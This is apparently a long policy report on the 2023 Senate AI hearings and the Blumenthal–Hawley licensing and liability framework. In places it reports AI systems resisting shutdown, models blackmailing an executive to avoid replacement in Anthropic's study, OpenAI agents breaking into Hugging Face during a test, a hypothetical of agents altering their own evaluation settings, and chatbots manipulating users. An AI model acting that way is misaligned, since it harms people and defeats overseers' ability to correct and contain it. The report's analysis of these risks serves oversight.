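Bengio explained loss of control by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a supplier can follow the wording and still defeat its purpose. An AI system might do the same with the goal its designers gave it. If it can reach the goal only while running, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if no one told it to preserve itself. People tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them. That is tolerable when the harm is minor, such as a chatbot insulting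 a customer, but a system more capable than its operators might leave them few chances to correct it.

He thought this scenario could arise within a few years. He also made the more modest claim that no existing system was demonstrably safe against it. A sceptic could accept that and still doubt that better models would ever develop such a drive. Bengio acknowledged the uncertainty and argued for prudence because the possible harm was so large.

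Bengio asked for licences for people as well as organisations, with duties to assess harm and allow independent audits. He also wanted the world to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Because some people would break any rule, he proposed research on defences against rogue AI in several highly secure laboratories under multilateral oversight, perhaps starting with the G7 countries. If one of the governments stopped being democratic, the others would still have defences. He told Blumenthal that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He referred to his calculations but did not present them, so the figure is mainly evidence of how strongly he believed in regulation.

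### Russell's control problem and his rules

Russell's research question was how people could "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". He traced the worry to Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, who said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His simplest example was King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell said social media companies had set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies.

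Russell thought language models were worse in one respect, because nobody knew what their objectives were. They learn by imitating human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell or to win someone's love. He suggested that this was why Sydney had urged Roose to leave his wife. Something in the conversation seemed to have activated a goal of courtship, and Sydney kept returning to it even when Roose tried to discuss garden rakes. This explanation fits the conversation but was hard to confirm because, as Russell himself stressed, the internal workings of such models were largely impossible to understand.

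His own group had produced firmer evidence that good performance can mislead. It found that an average human using an unusual style could defeat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Amodei's tests could mislead in the same way, because a model might pass a thorough set of ordinary cases and fail on one that no tester had imagined.

Russell conceded that no one knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threatened humanity's existence, so he proposed minimum requirements instead. Governments would license providers and register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. People would have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a machine, and no algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being. Providers would have to build in an off switch for each system and all its copies, and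 use it if the system replicated itself or broke into other computers. The government would remove a system from the market for unacceptable behaviour, which ranged from helping terrorists build biological weapons to defaming a real person.

Russell did not think licensing had to be a heavy burden. He wrote that an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Restaurant inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, but Russell admitted that there was no accepted design for AI with reasonably guaranteed safety. He would still have placed the burden of proof on the provider, and he accepted ("so be it") that a company might be unable to show that its system met the criteria.

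Compulsory removal from the market was meant to redirect private money. At the hearing, Russell put investment in artificial general intelligence at roughly $10 billion a month. His written testimony gave a lower figure, $20 billion for the first three months of 2023, which was still about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period and more than any government agency could match. A company would have a strong reason to pay for the research itself if a fault could keep its product off the market until it proved that the fault would never recur.

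Applied literally, the rule might have removed every model from the market, because no developer could promise that its model would never invent a false accusation. Russell cited one against a law professor, which Marcus had also cited in May, and another against an Australian mayor. He told the senators that the difficulty of complying was no excuse. In practice, a regulator would probably have overlooked most cases of defamation and removed models only for the worst offences, giving companies less reason to fix the underlying problem.

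Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls but remembered from his years as state attorney general that many consumers ignored them. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat" with real enforcement powers. To stop criminals who would ignore any regulator, Russell suggested changing hardware so that computers would run only software they could verify was safe. He thought this might be feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips, though he said it would be a huge effort for governments, industry and users.

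### Blumenthal's agency with a research role

In May, Blumenthal had named job losses as his biggest nightmare and doubted that a new agency could keep up with the companies. In July, he opened by describing public fear of an AI "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" and possibly able to create pandemic viruses. He said the witnesses' written statements reinforced those fears and that he had concluded the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency". He still counted job losses among the worst nightmares but mentioned them after extinction.

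Blumenthal wanted the agency to be more than "a reactive body". It would invest in research on countermeasures against AI that had escaped control, such as a system that resisted being turned off or one that launched a nuclear response to an attack that had not happened. He later compared this work to the development of seat belts and air bags. Bengio had a similar idea, but he imagined several non-profit laboratories across allied countries, with some of the research classified. Blumenthal wanted a single national body that would license developers, enforce the rules, fund defences and cooperate with other governments. It would need many more scientists, and he had said in May that governments struggled to afford them.

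Blumenthal also conflated two forecasts when he told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for people misusing AI in biology. He expected dangerous autonomous systems later, though possibly not much later. Bengio answered that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. In his written testimony, Russell listed several conceptual breakthroughs that were still missing and said it was very difficult to predict when they would come. Using the shorter date for superhuman AI made the case for quick legislation sound stronger, but it obscured which danger would come first.

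The hearing also covered nearer dangers. Just after comparing the witnesses' warnings to a blaring siren, Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election, because nothing focused Congress's attention better. He later asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as aviation companies do to the Federal Aviation Administration, and all three witnesses supported the idea. Amodei also backed "safety brakes", a means of shutting down a dangerous system, because he expected testers to approve an unsafe model at least once. The next day, the summary in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Blumenthal's office, had a separate heading for rogue AI and did not mention jobs.

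### The biological forecast in 2025 and 2026

Amodei's two to three years would end between July 2025 and July 2026. Shortly before that, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company could no longer clearly rule out a serious risk that the model might help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model could do so. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's system card stated that the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

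A more direct test, however, found no clear benefit from AI. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. One group could use leading language models and the other had only the internet. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial shows that practical skill was still a barrier for beginners in 2025. It doesn't show what a trained biologist could do, or what anyone could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

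Companies still treat the risk as real. In November 2026 Anthropic put strong biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, its generally available model, and required organisations to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model under another name. Amodei was about right on when developers would start restricting their models because of biology. His stronger forecast, that models would be able to supply every missing piece, has not been publicly proven. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and Semafor reported that he still counted individuals creating biological weapons among the plausible disasters.

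### Evidence on loss of control

Researchers have since tested Bengio's argument about shutdown on real models. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 leading models in a fictional company and gave them access to emails revealing that the company planned to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from every developer in the study behaved harmfully in at least some cases.

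The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use at the time. The result still supports Bengio's reasoning, because nobody had told the models to preserve themselves. It does not establish whether a system could successfully resist its operators.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, found broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about how likely one was over the next several years. In Bengio's terms, the systems' limited intellectual power was preventing a loss of control more than their alignment was, and developers were increasing that power every few months.

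### Amodei's proposals in 2026

Congress had not made safety tests compulsory by the dates Amodei gave Hawley in 2023. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Amodei asked for more during 2026. In January, according to Semafor, he called in an essay for controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules. In September he called for a slowdown, which he had described in 2023 as a possible side effect of testing. Altman, who had told the Senate in 2025 that compulsory vetting before release would be disastrous, supported that call.

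Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. The power to block training goes beyond the tests he proposed to Blumenthal's subcommittee and is close to a licensing authority's, although companies would not necessarily need permission before they began training. The waiting period addresses a danger that his 2023 recommendations did not cover, which is that AI systems would help develop their successors faster than anyone could test them.

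## The licence and oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the July hearing. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. The announcement from Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) also described the principles as "a solid starting point", which was more accurate.

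The one-page framework has five parts. The first would create a licensing regime and an oversight body to run it. The others cover legal liability, export restrictions, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. The licensing part is only five sentences long, and the senators left most of the difficult decisions to whoever drafted the bill.

### Who would need a licence

The first sentence of the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. In May, Altman had asked for licences for the most capable models, while Montgomery had wanted rules for risky uses. Blumenthal and Hawley adopted both approaches, so a company could need a licence because its model was powerful or because of how customers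 used it.

The framework does not define "sophisticated", set a compute threshold or list dangerous abilities, so GPT-4 is the only guide to what the word means. If GPT-4 remained the standard, the rule would cover more companies every year as the cost of matching it fell. If the standard rose with the best models, a model that needed a licence in 2023 might not need one in 2026, though it would be no less dangerous.

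The second group is also hard to define, because whether a situation is high-risk depends on the user, while the duty falls on the developer. If a company sold software that sorts family photographs by the people in them, and a police force used it to identify protesters, the company could become subject to licensing without knowing it. The framework applies only to companies, so on a literal reading a university laboratory or a lone programmer could do the same work without a licence.

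### What a licence holder would have to do

A licence would require the developer to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. Risk management usually means a standing process for finding and reducing dangers. Data governance covers what data a company collects, where it comes from and who may use it. Blumenthal had raised the idea of incident reporting in July.

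The framework would require a company to run testing "programs", but it names no standard that a model must pass. A developer could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, find that it helps a great deal, record the result and still meet all four conditions. Altman's proposal to Kennedy in May was stricter, because it included tests that a model had to pass.

Blumenthal and Hawley had a good reason to leave out pass marks, since Altman's June letter had shown that even the leading developer couldn't supply them. But they could still have listed the dangers a company must test for. Witnesses had named several, including help with pathogens and a model's ability to copy itself. The framework mentions none of these and never uses the words "catastrophic" or "existential". The harms it names are mostly familiar to prosecutors and consumer lawyers, such as sexual deepfakes, breaches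 of privacy and interference in elections.

CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, similarly wrote that policymakers would need to define the key elements of AI safety, responsibility and harm before they could license companies properly. It suggested starting with its work on a database of AI incidents. That would help with false arrests and fraud, which have already happened many times, but past incidents are a poor guide to harms that have not yet happened, such as a pandemic caused with the help of AI.

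### The oversight body's powers and staff

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this covers applicants but not companies that already hold a licence. The senators probably meant both, because a duty to maintain safety programmes has little effect if no one checks them later. If a bill copied the phrase, a company could build a safety team for its application and dismiss it afterwards without being audited.

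The body would also cooperate with other enforcers. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed "considering" concurrent powers for state attorneys general to enforce the same rules, but did not commit to granting them. Blumenthal told the September hearing that he and Hawley, as former attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers. State enforcement would have allowed action even if the federal body were idle or underfunded, but states could have interpreted "high-risk" differently.

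The oversight body would also monitor and report on technological developments and economic effects, including effects on employment. This was the framework's only response to the job losses that Blumenthal had called his biggest nightmare. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing on 12 September, he began by saying that the framework didn't deal directly with unemployment, but at the end he said it "very much focuses on treatment of workers", including more training. The published page contains nothing about training.

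The last sentence calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the staff, in response to Hawley's complaint in May that companies tend to capture the agencies that regulate them. The rules would also address the revolving door, in which officials leave for well-paid jobs at companies they used to oversee. But they would make recruitment harder, because many of the people who understood large models in 2023 worked for or owned shares in the companies that built them.

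The framework omits two things that Blumenthal had asked for. In May he warned that a body without enough money and expertise would be helpless, but the framework does not include a budget or source of funds. In July he wanted an agency that would pay for research on countermeasures against AI that had escaped control, but the body in the framework would only monitor and report. The framework also calls the body "independent" but does not specify who would appoint its leaders or whether a president could dismiss them.

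### Registration or permission

The licensing part first requires companies to "register" with the oversight body, then refers to "licensing requirements" that include registering information about models. It does not explicitly forbid companies to develop or release a model without a licence, or give the body power to refuse or revoke one. Revocation was already a familiar idea, since Graham and Altman had agreed on it in May.

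Blumenthal and Hawley almost certainly wanted more than a register of companies, since the heading uses the term "licensing regime" and a licence is ordinarily something that can be refused. Journalists and lawyers described the proposal differently. WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), described a plan to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licences. Quartz (2023) wrote that the regime would determine who could develop high-risk models. The lawyers at Inside Privacy kept closer to the wording and described which companies would have to register.

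The new body would need much more to issue licences than to keep a register. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, treats registration and licensing as separate instruments, alongside disclosure and auditing. A register needs a form, a database and a penalty for companies that don't sign up. A licensing authority also needs grounds for refusal, scientists who can apply them and a procedure for appeals. The framework could have set up a register with few changes, but licensing required decisions that Blumenthal and Hawley had postponed.

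### Smith supports a licence to deploy

Of the three witnesses at the September hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft supported the licence most fully. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he argued that developers may find the limits of a frontier model's abilities only after people begin to use it. He therefore thought the risks were too important to leave to the companies' own rules. He wanted licence holders to notify the government before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside experts for some of the testing.

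Smith also wanted licences for the data centres that run these models, which the framework does not mention. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security and know who its customers were. It would also need a way to shut down an AI system that controlled something like a power grid. Developers of highly capable models could use only licensed data centres. Large data centres are fewer and easier to find than programmers, so licensing them would give a regulator a practical way to intervene. It would also suit Microsoft, which rented out such data centres and could afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

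Blumenthal asked whether the licence and the oversight body would be enough. Smith answered that a licence was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but couldn't address every harm. He compared it to the licence a person needs before driving a car on the road. He said other agencies would still have to learn to assess AI in their own fields, because nobody would want to move drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration to the new body. Blumenthal agreed and said existing regulators would also continue to cover aircraft, toys and cars.

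Ossoff, who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, then asked whether the licence would allow a company to train a model, sell access to it or use it in a product. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. His example was Boeing, which builds a new aircraft and must get it certified as safe before United Airlines can fly it. A future model, which he called GPT-12, would likewise need certification before release. The developer might also have to tell an authority when a training run began and ended.

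Smith's plan was narrower than the framework, which covers companies "developing" models. A company could train any model as long as it gave notice. His two comparisons also describe different powers. The state can revoke a dangerous driver's licence, while an aircraft certificate covers a single design, much like the approval of a drug. Blumenthal did not say which power he wanted.

Smith acknowledged that choosing a threshold was difficult. He said regulators could manage a model like GPT-4, which was expensive to create and might do 10,000 things well, because only a handful of such models would exist. But he imagined an academic building a small open-source model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create the next virus. That model might be more dangerous than GPT-4, but a threshold based on size or general ability would miss it. Smith also did not want a licence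 so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one, and he offered no rule that would cover the academic without covering everyone else.

Hawley's exchange with Smith showed how a company could use its support for a future law to avoid an immediate commitment. Hawley was less interested in the design of a future licence than in what Microsoft would do that day. He asked Smith to raise the Bing chatbot's minimum age from 13 and brought up the same chatbot's Sydney episode. Smith would not commit himself. He said he wasn't asking for trust, and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley replied that no such obligation existed, and Smith said he had meant the one in the senators' framework.

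### Dally would regulate uses

NVIDIA designed the chips on which most leading developers trained their models, and its chief scientist, William Dally, did not want training to require a licence. In his written statement, Dally (2023), *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, he noted that doctors, pilots and bankers already need licences because their mistakes can hurt people, and wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need them as well. When he spoke to the senators, he said "could" instead, and only "when necessary". He thought existing laws were adequate for start-ups working on models, and that the government should regulate these companies like any other business.

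When Ossoff asked him where to draw the line, Dally compared a model that chooses a medical procedure with one that controls the temperature of a building. A mistake by the first could kill someone, while a mistake by the second might waste some electricity. This is a sensible way to rank products with one purpose, but it is much less useful for a model like GPT-4, which could answer questions about both subjects.

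Dally's more serious objection was that regulators could control the use and deployment of models much better than their creation. He said the parameters of even very large models would fit on a big USB drive, and that people could train a model in a data centre anywhere in the world. If the United States made it hard to create models, researchers would create them elsewhere. This argument suited his company, whose customers bought chips to create models, but that doesn't make it wrong. Its weakness is that the use of a copied model is also hard to control, particularly on a computer kept offline.

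He also denied the danger that the July hearing had focused on. "Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality," he wrote. He wrote that AI was a software program rather than a nuclear reactor. In his view, a model can do only what its developers train it to do and can affect only what they connect to its output, so people can stay in charge by putting a human between the model and anything that could cause serious harm. Blumenthal answered that science fiction "has a way of coming true".

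Dally's account describes a chatbot with no tools fairly well, but it does not cover an AI agent, which a developer deliberately connects to the internet and allows to write and run its own software. Dally warns in the same testimony that frontier models may have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect. An operator who doesn't know what a model can do may not know which connections are safe.

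### Hartzog asks for more than procedures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called the usual proposals for AI "half measures" in Hartzog (2023), *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. His examples were transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles and giving people more control over their data. He considered all of these necessary, but wrote that "a checklist is no match for the staggering fortune" available to companies, which had learned to turn such duties into paperwork while keeping the business models that caused the harm.

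Hartzog supported licences because they could reverse the burden of proof. A company would have to prove itself trustworthy before it entered the market, whereas most consumer law lets it sell a product and leaves the public to show that the product caused harm. He combined licensing with strong liability rules and with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality like those a lawyer owes a client. A new federal agency could coordinate the work, and he wanted more money and staff for the Federal Trade Commission.

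Hartzog praised the framework for using many different tools, but his criticism applies to its four licence conditions, because a company can maintain a risk management programme on paper without changing what it sells. When Blumenthal asked about election deepfakes, Hartzog gave a more useful definition of a half measure, as something that makes people think they have done enough but does not disrupt the financial incentives behind the problem. A register would not disrupt those incentives, but a licence that the oversight body could refuse would, because refusal would shut the company out of its market.

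Hartzog also wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He proposed banning emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places, among other things. He wrote that making such tools more accurate would only make them more attractive to people who wished to abuse them. The framework, by contrast, gave facial recognition as an example of something to license. The public would take a licence to mean that the government had examined and accepted a product, and Hartzog thought no government should accept some of these systems.

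Hirono said she was not sure what a full measure would be for a technology that anyone could use for anything. Kennedy praised Blumenthal and Hawley's knowledge but said the Senate was not nearly ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He preferred small steps, such as his bill with Brian Schatz of Hawaii to tell consumers when a machine had produced something and who owned the machine.

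### Limits on exports

The framework would also use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to keep advanced AI models, chips and related equipment from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. In October 2022 the Biden administration had already used existing powers to block sales to China of certain high-performance chips and the equipment to make them.

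Blumenthal compared the problem to nuclear proliferation, which governments limit by restricting a few technologies that weapons programmes need. Dally objected that AI had no such chokepoint. He said companies in Asia and Europe also made chips that could run AI, and customers who couldn't buy from NVIDIA would buy from them. Programmers would then write their software for the foreign chips, and the United States would lose its lead. NVIDIA had an interest in selling more chips, and Dally did not say how close those competitors were to matching NVIDIA.

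Under Smith's proposal, the government might let NVIDIA sell chips to a country of some concern if a trusted company ran them in a licensed data centre, checked its customers and blocked certain uses. He accepted that a company might lose sales and said protecting people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Hawley thought Microsoft's presence in China contradicted this and urged it to leave. Smith refused, although China provided only 1.5 percent of the company's revenue, because he thought American companies there were safer with an American data centre.

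Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal pointed out that most AI companies rent computing power instead of buying chips, so a Chinese military contractor could use American hardware that never left the United States. He said cloud companies must not become a way around export controls. The framework restricts the "transfer" of models and hardware, and anyone drafting the legislation would have had to decide whether renting counted as a transfer.

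### Four cases the framework would have to settle

Suppose a large laboratory finishes training a model more capable than any on the market. The framework would clearly require the laboratory to register and maintain the four programmes, but it is less clear whether a laboratory that already had a licence would need another for the new model. The conditions apply to developers, which suggests that the laboratory would need only one licence and would update its entry in the register. It could then release the model without waiting for approval. If the licence worked like Smith's aircraft certificate, the release might have to wait for months. Under either interpretation, the framework has no rule that would stop the release if tests showed that the model could help someone make a virus.

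An open-weight release would be harder to oversee. A company that published the parameters of a model like GPT-4 would need to register, but the framework never mentions open models. The developer couldn't report most adverse incidents, because it would not see what people did with their copies. It is also uncertain whether someone who retrained the model to remove its safeguards would count as a developer. Ossoff asked the witnesses how anyone could police a dangerous model on a device that was not online. Hartzog replied that there were limits to what a government could know, and that trying to track every copy would require unprecedented surveillance.

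The export provision might have affected open models more than the licence would. Publishing a model makes it available to everyone, including users in China and Russia, so a strict reading of "transfer" would prohibit publishing any advanced model. Nothing in the framework suggests that Blumenthal and Hawley intended this. Smith had asked Congress to think carefully about open source, and a bill would have needed to explicitly exempt open models or ban them.

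The framework names facial recognition and has no exemption for small companies, so a vendor with six employees would need the same four programmes as OpenAI. Many vendors adapt a model that another company built, and the framework does not specify which company would need the licence. It also does not distinguish between unlocking a phone and searching a crowd for a suspect. A vendor's testing programme should reveal whether its software misidentifies one group of people far more often than others, but the framework sets no error rate at which the vendor would have to stop selling it.

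The last case is a powerful model that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that no customer was using broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Dally had assured the senators that an AI system "resides exactly where we put it", but these agents did not stay where OpenAI had put them.

OpenAI would have needed a licence under the framework because it develops general-purpose models, but the licence might have done little to prevent the break-in. The framework requires testing before deployment, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. It does not require developers to contain a model during testing, unless the oversight body treated containment as part of risk management. Smith's licence to deploy would not yet have applied. Altman's original proposal in May 2023 also covered development, so an agency could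 have set security conditions before the test began.

The duty to report adverse incidents would have been more useful. An attack on another company is an adverse incident under almost any definition, but an attack inside the developer less clearly qualifies. If agents under test broke into their own developer's computers and changed the evaluation settings, no outsider would suffer direct harm, and a company that wanted to keep this quiet could argue that it was an internal fault. Yet for a regulator worried about loss of control, it would be one of the most important reports of the year. The framework does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or give the oversight body power to halt further tests.

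Blumenthal and Hawley also asked Congress to consider giving state attorneys general concurrent powers, which might have let them enforce the conditions of any licence issued to OpenAI.

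## Liability, disclosure and consumer safeguards in the framework

The second part of the framework deals with harm that has already happened. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both the oversight body and injured people to be able to hold an AI company liable when its models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other "cognizable harms", according to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office. A harm is cognizable if a court accepts it as grounds for a case. A false accusation of a crime would qualify, because defamation law already covers it, but losing a job to a chatbot probably would not.

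Hawley cared most about the private right of action, which lets people sue without waiting for a government agency. At the July hearing, as Hendrix transcribed it, he said that rights don't mean anything if people "can't get into court to enforce 'em". Private lawsuits can go ahead even when an agency is short of money or too friendly with the industry. But they are expensive, as Hawley recognised at another AI hearing in early 2024, when he asked whether someone whose reputation had been ruined by a manipulated picture was supposed to file a lawsuit. "Most people don't have money for that," he said, according to *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*, from Senator Hawley's office. The framework sets no minimum payment for victims and doesn't require a losing company to pay the victim's legal fees.

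Blumenthal and Hawley also asked Congress to directly prohibit some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-made child abuse material, and to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI.

### Whether a chatbot's output is someone else's content

Section 230 protects an online service only when someone else provided the information at issue, so it doesn't protect a service that helped create it. It is not obvious who provides a chatbot's words.

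*Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that many courts apply a "material contribution" test, under which a service loses its immunity if it materially contributed to whatever made the content unlawful. In a case about the flat-sharing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that the site contributed to housing discrimination through a search system that limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, but not by providing an open text box where users described the flatmate they wanted.

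A company could argue that its chatbot is like a search engine because the model learned from text other people wrote and produces nothing until a user types a prompt. Courts have protected search engines from claims over their results, and two trial courts have protected them from claims over automatically suggested search terms. In one appeal, a man complained that a Google result wrongly linked him to a child indecency case. Google won because it had only made small changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces.

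This comparison works best when a chatbot closely summarises a web page, and is much weaker when the model invents something, as in the false harassment accusation that Marcus described to the subcommittee. No website had published that accusation, so there was no other author to sue. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who warned that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone".

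Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said it will not protect content that ChatGPT creates. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 argument, according to GZERO Media. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in March 2023 that the law should protect ChatGPT. But in 2026 she told Reason that AI companies at least partly create the output and therefore fall outside the law's protection. She still thought it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them.

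### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their bill on 14 June 2023 rather than wait for the courts. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), a release from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal called it "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI". According to the release, the bill would empower Americans to sue AI companies, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) only removes a defence. Section 230 would no longer have blocked a claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. A victim would still have needed a claim under some other law.

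On 11 December 2023, ten organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the bill. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They objected mainly that the bill did not require the AI to have made the content unlawful (R Street Institute, *S. 1993 Coalition Letter*, 2023). They argued that if a musician wrote libellous lyrics and used an AI tool to sing them, the tool's maker could lose its immunity.

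That example is convincing. The coalition also argued that ordinary autocomplete counts as generative AI, so a social network offering it could face lawsuits over everything its users post. This depends on how a court would read the definition, which covers systems capable of generating "novel text, video, images, audio, and other media". The coalition replaced that list with "[content]" when it quoted the definition. The definition needed rewriting under either reading. If the "and" means that a system must be able to produce all of these, the bill excludes autocomplete but also text-only chatbots, which the sponsors can't have intended. If producing one is enough, the bill could cover autocomplete, as the coalition argued.

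The coalition was also worried about content moderation and state censorship. A platform that used a language model to flag abusive posts might lose its immunity for those moderation decisions. In March 2023 a Texas legislator introduced a bill to criminalise telling people how to get abortion pills. Section 230 would have prevented Texas from enforcing such a law against websites that hosted other people's posts, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have removed this protection from sites that used generative AI.

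The coalition exaggerated when it wrote that websites would become liable for virtually all their content, because a website without immunity can still win in court. But Section 230 lets a judge dismiss many claims early, before the parties spend heavily on evidence. Without that protection, a small website might settle a weak claim because it couldn't afford to fight it.

Two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote but fails if any senator objects. "It doesn't contain regulation," he said, according to Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which opposed the bill but quoted the debate at length. He argued that it would simply let parents sue AI companies on the same terms as any other company. He said 58% of young people had used generative AI in the past year, and almost 30% had used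 it to deal with anxiety or mental health problems. He also mentioned a user who killed himself after a chatbot asked why he hadn't done so sooner.

Ted Cruz objected because the Commerce Committee, where he was the senior Republican, had not considered the bill and no one had testified about its effects. He also did not want to let trial lawyers "sue the living daylights out of every technology company for AI" while America was competing with China. Hawley reminded him that he had once favoured opening the courts to people with complaints against technology companies. Cruz said he still did, but in a more targeted way. Hawley's reply addressed the principle of equal treatment but not the coalition's objections to the wording.

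Hawley also cited the Sydney chatbot's advice to Kevin Roose to leave his wife as an example. Techdirt asked what Roose could have sued Microsoft for, and it's hard to think of anything. The suicide is a much better example because a family might sue for negligence or a defective product, though it would have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death.

Courts have since reached some of the results the sponsors wanted, without a new law. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), federal courts in California indicated that Section 230 might not protect advertising that a platform's AI tools had altered, according to Crowell & Moring. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter wrote that if other courts agree with *Bouck*, platforms may become liable for such ads. Another 2024 ruling let X keep its immunity when it used AI for moderation, one of the uses the coalition had feared would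 lose protection. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot company Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in one lawsuit.

OpenAI's 2025 court win in Georgia showed that an AI company can defeat a lawsuit without immunity. A radio host had sued over false statements ChatGPT generated about him. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court ruled that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company may find a prominent warning much cheaper than a more accurate model.

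### Disclosure, labels and human review

Someone who doesn't know that an AI system made a decision is unlikely to challenge it. Suppose a company's software rejects a job application from a 58-year-old engineer. Under the framework, the company would have to tell her that AI was involved and let her ask for a human review. The developer would have to give the company essential information about the software's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate the software and might find that it rejected older people more often. The oversight body would run a public database of serious incidents and failures that caused harm. Together, these measures would give the engineer a much better chance of proving age discrimination.

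The human review could still be inadequate, because the framework doesn't require the reviewer to have enough time, information or authority to overrule the software. A busy manager might approve whatever it recommended. The framework lists notice among the "safety brakes" that companies must have in high-risk situations, but it doesn't mention any way to shut down a dangerous AI system.

The framework has no provision for information about dangerous abilities that only the government should see. It would have developers disclose safety information to users, and its public database would make more of that information available to anyone. In July, Amodei had withheld the details of Anthropic's biology study from the public to avoid helping attackers. A bill would have needed a confidential channel for results like his.

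Users would also have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. A watermark is a signal in a file that software can detect. It would help a newspaper identify a picture made with a mainstream company's AI product. But a criminal could use an open-weight model and disable the watermark, so a picture without one might still be fake. People might also trust unmarked pictures more than they did before.

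The framework is vaguest about personal data and children. It calls for consumers to have "control" over how AI systems use their data and for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. Blumenthal and Hawley did not specify either until they wrote separate bills in 2025.

### The hearings on journalism and election deepfakes

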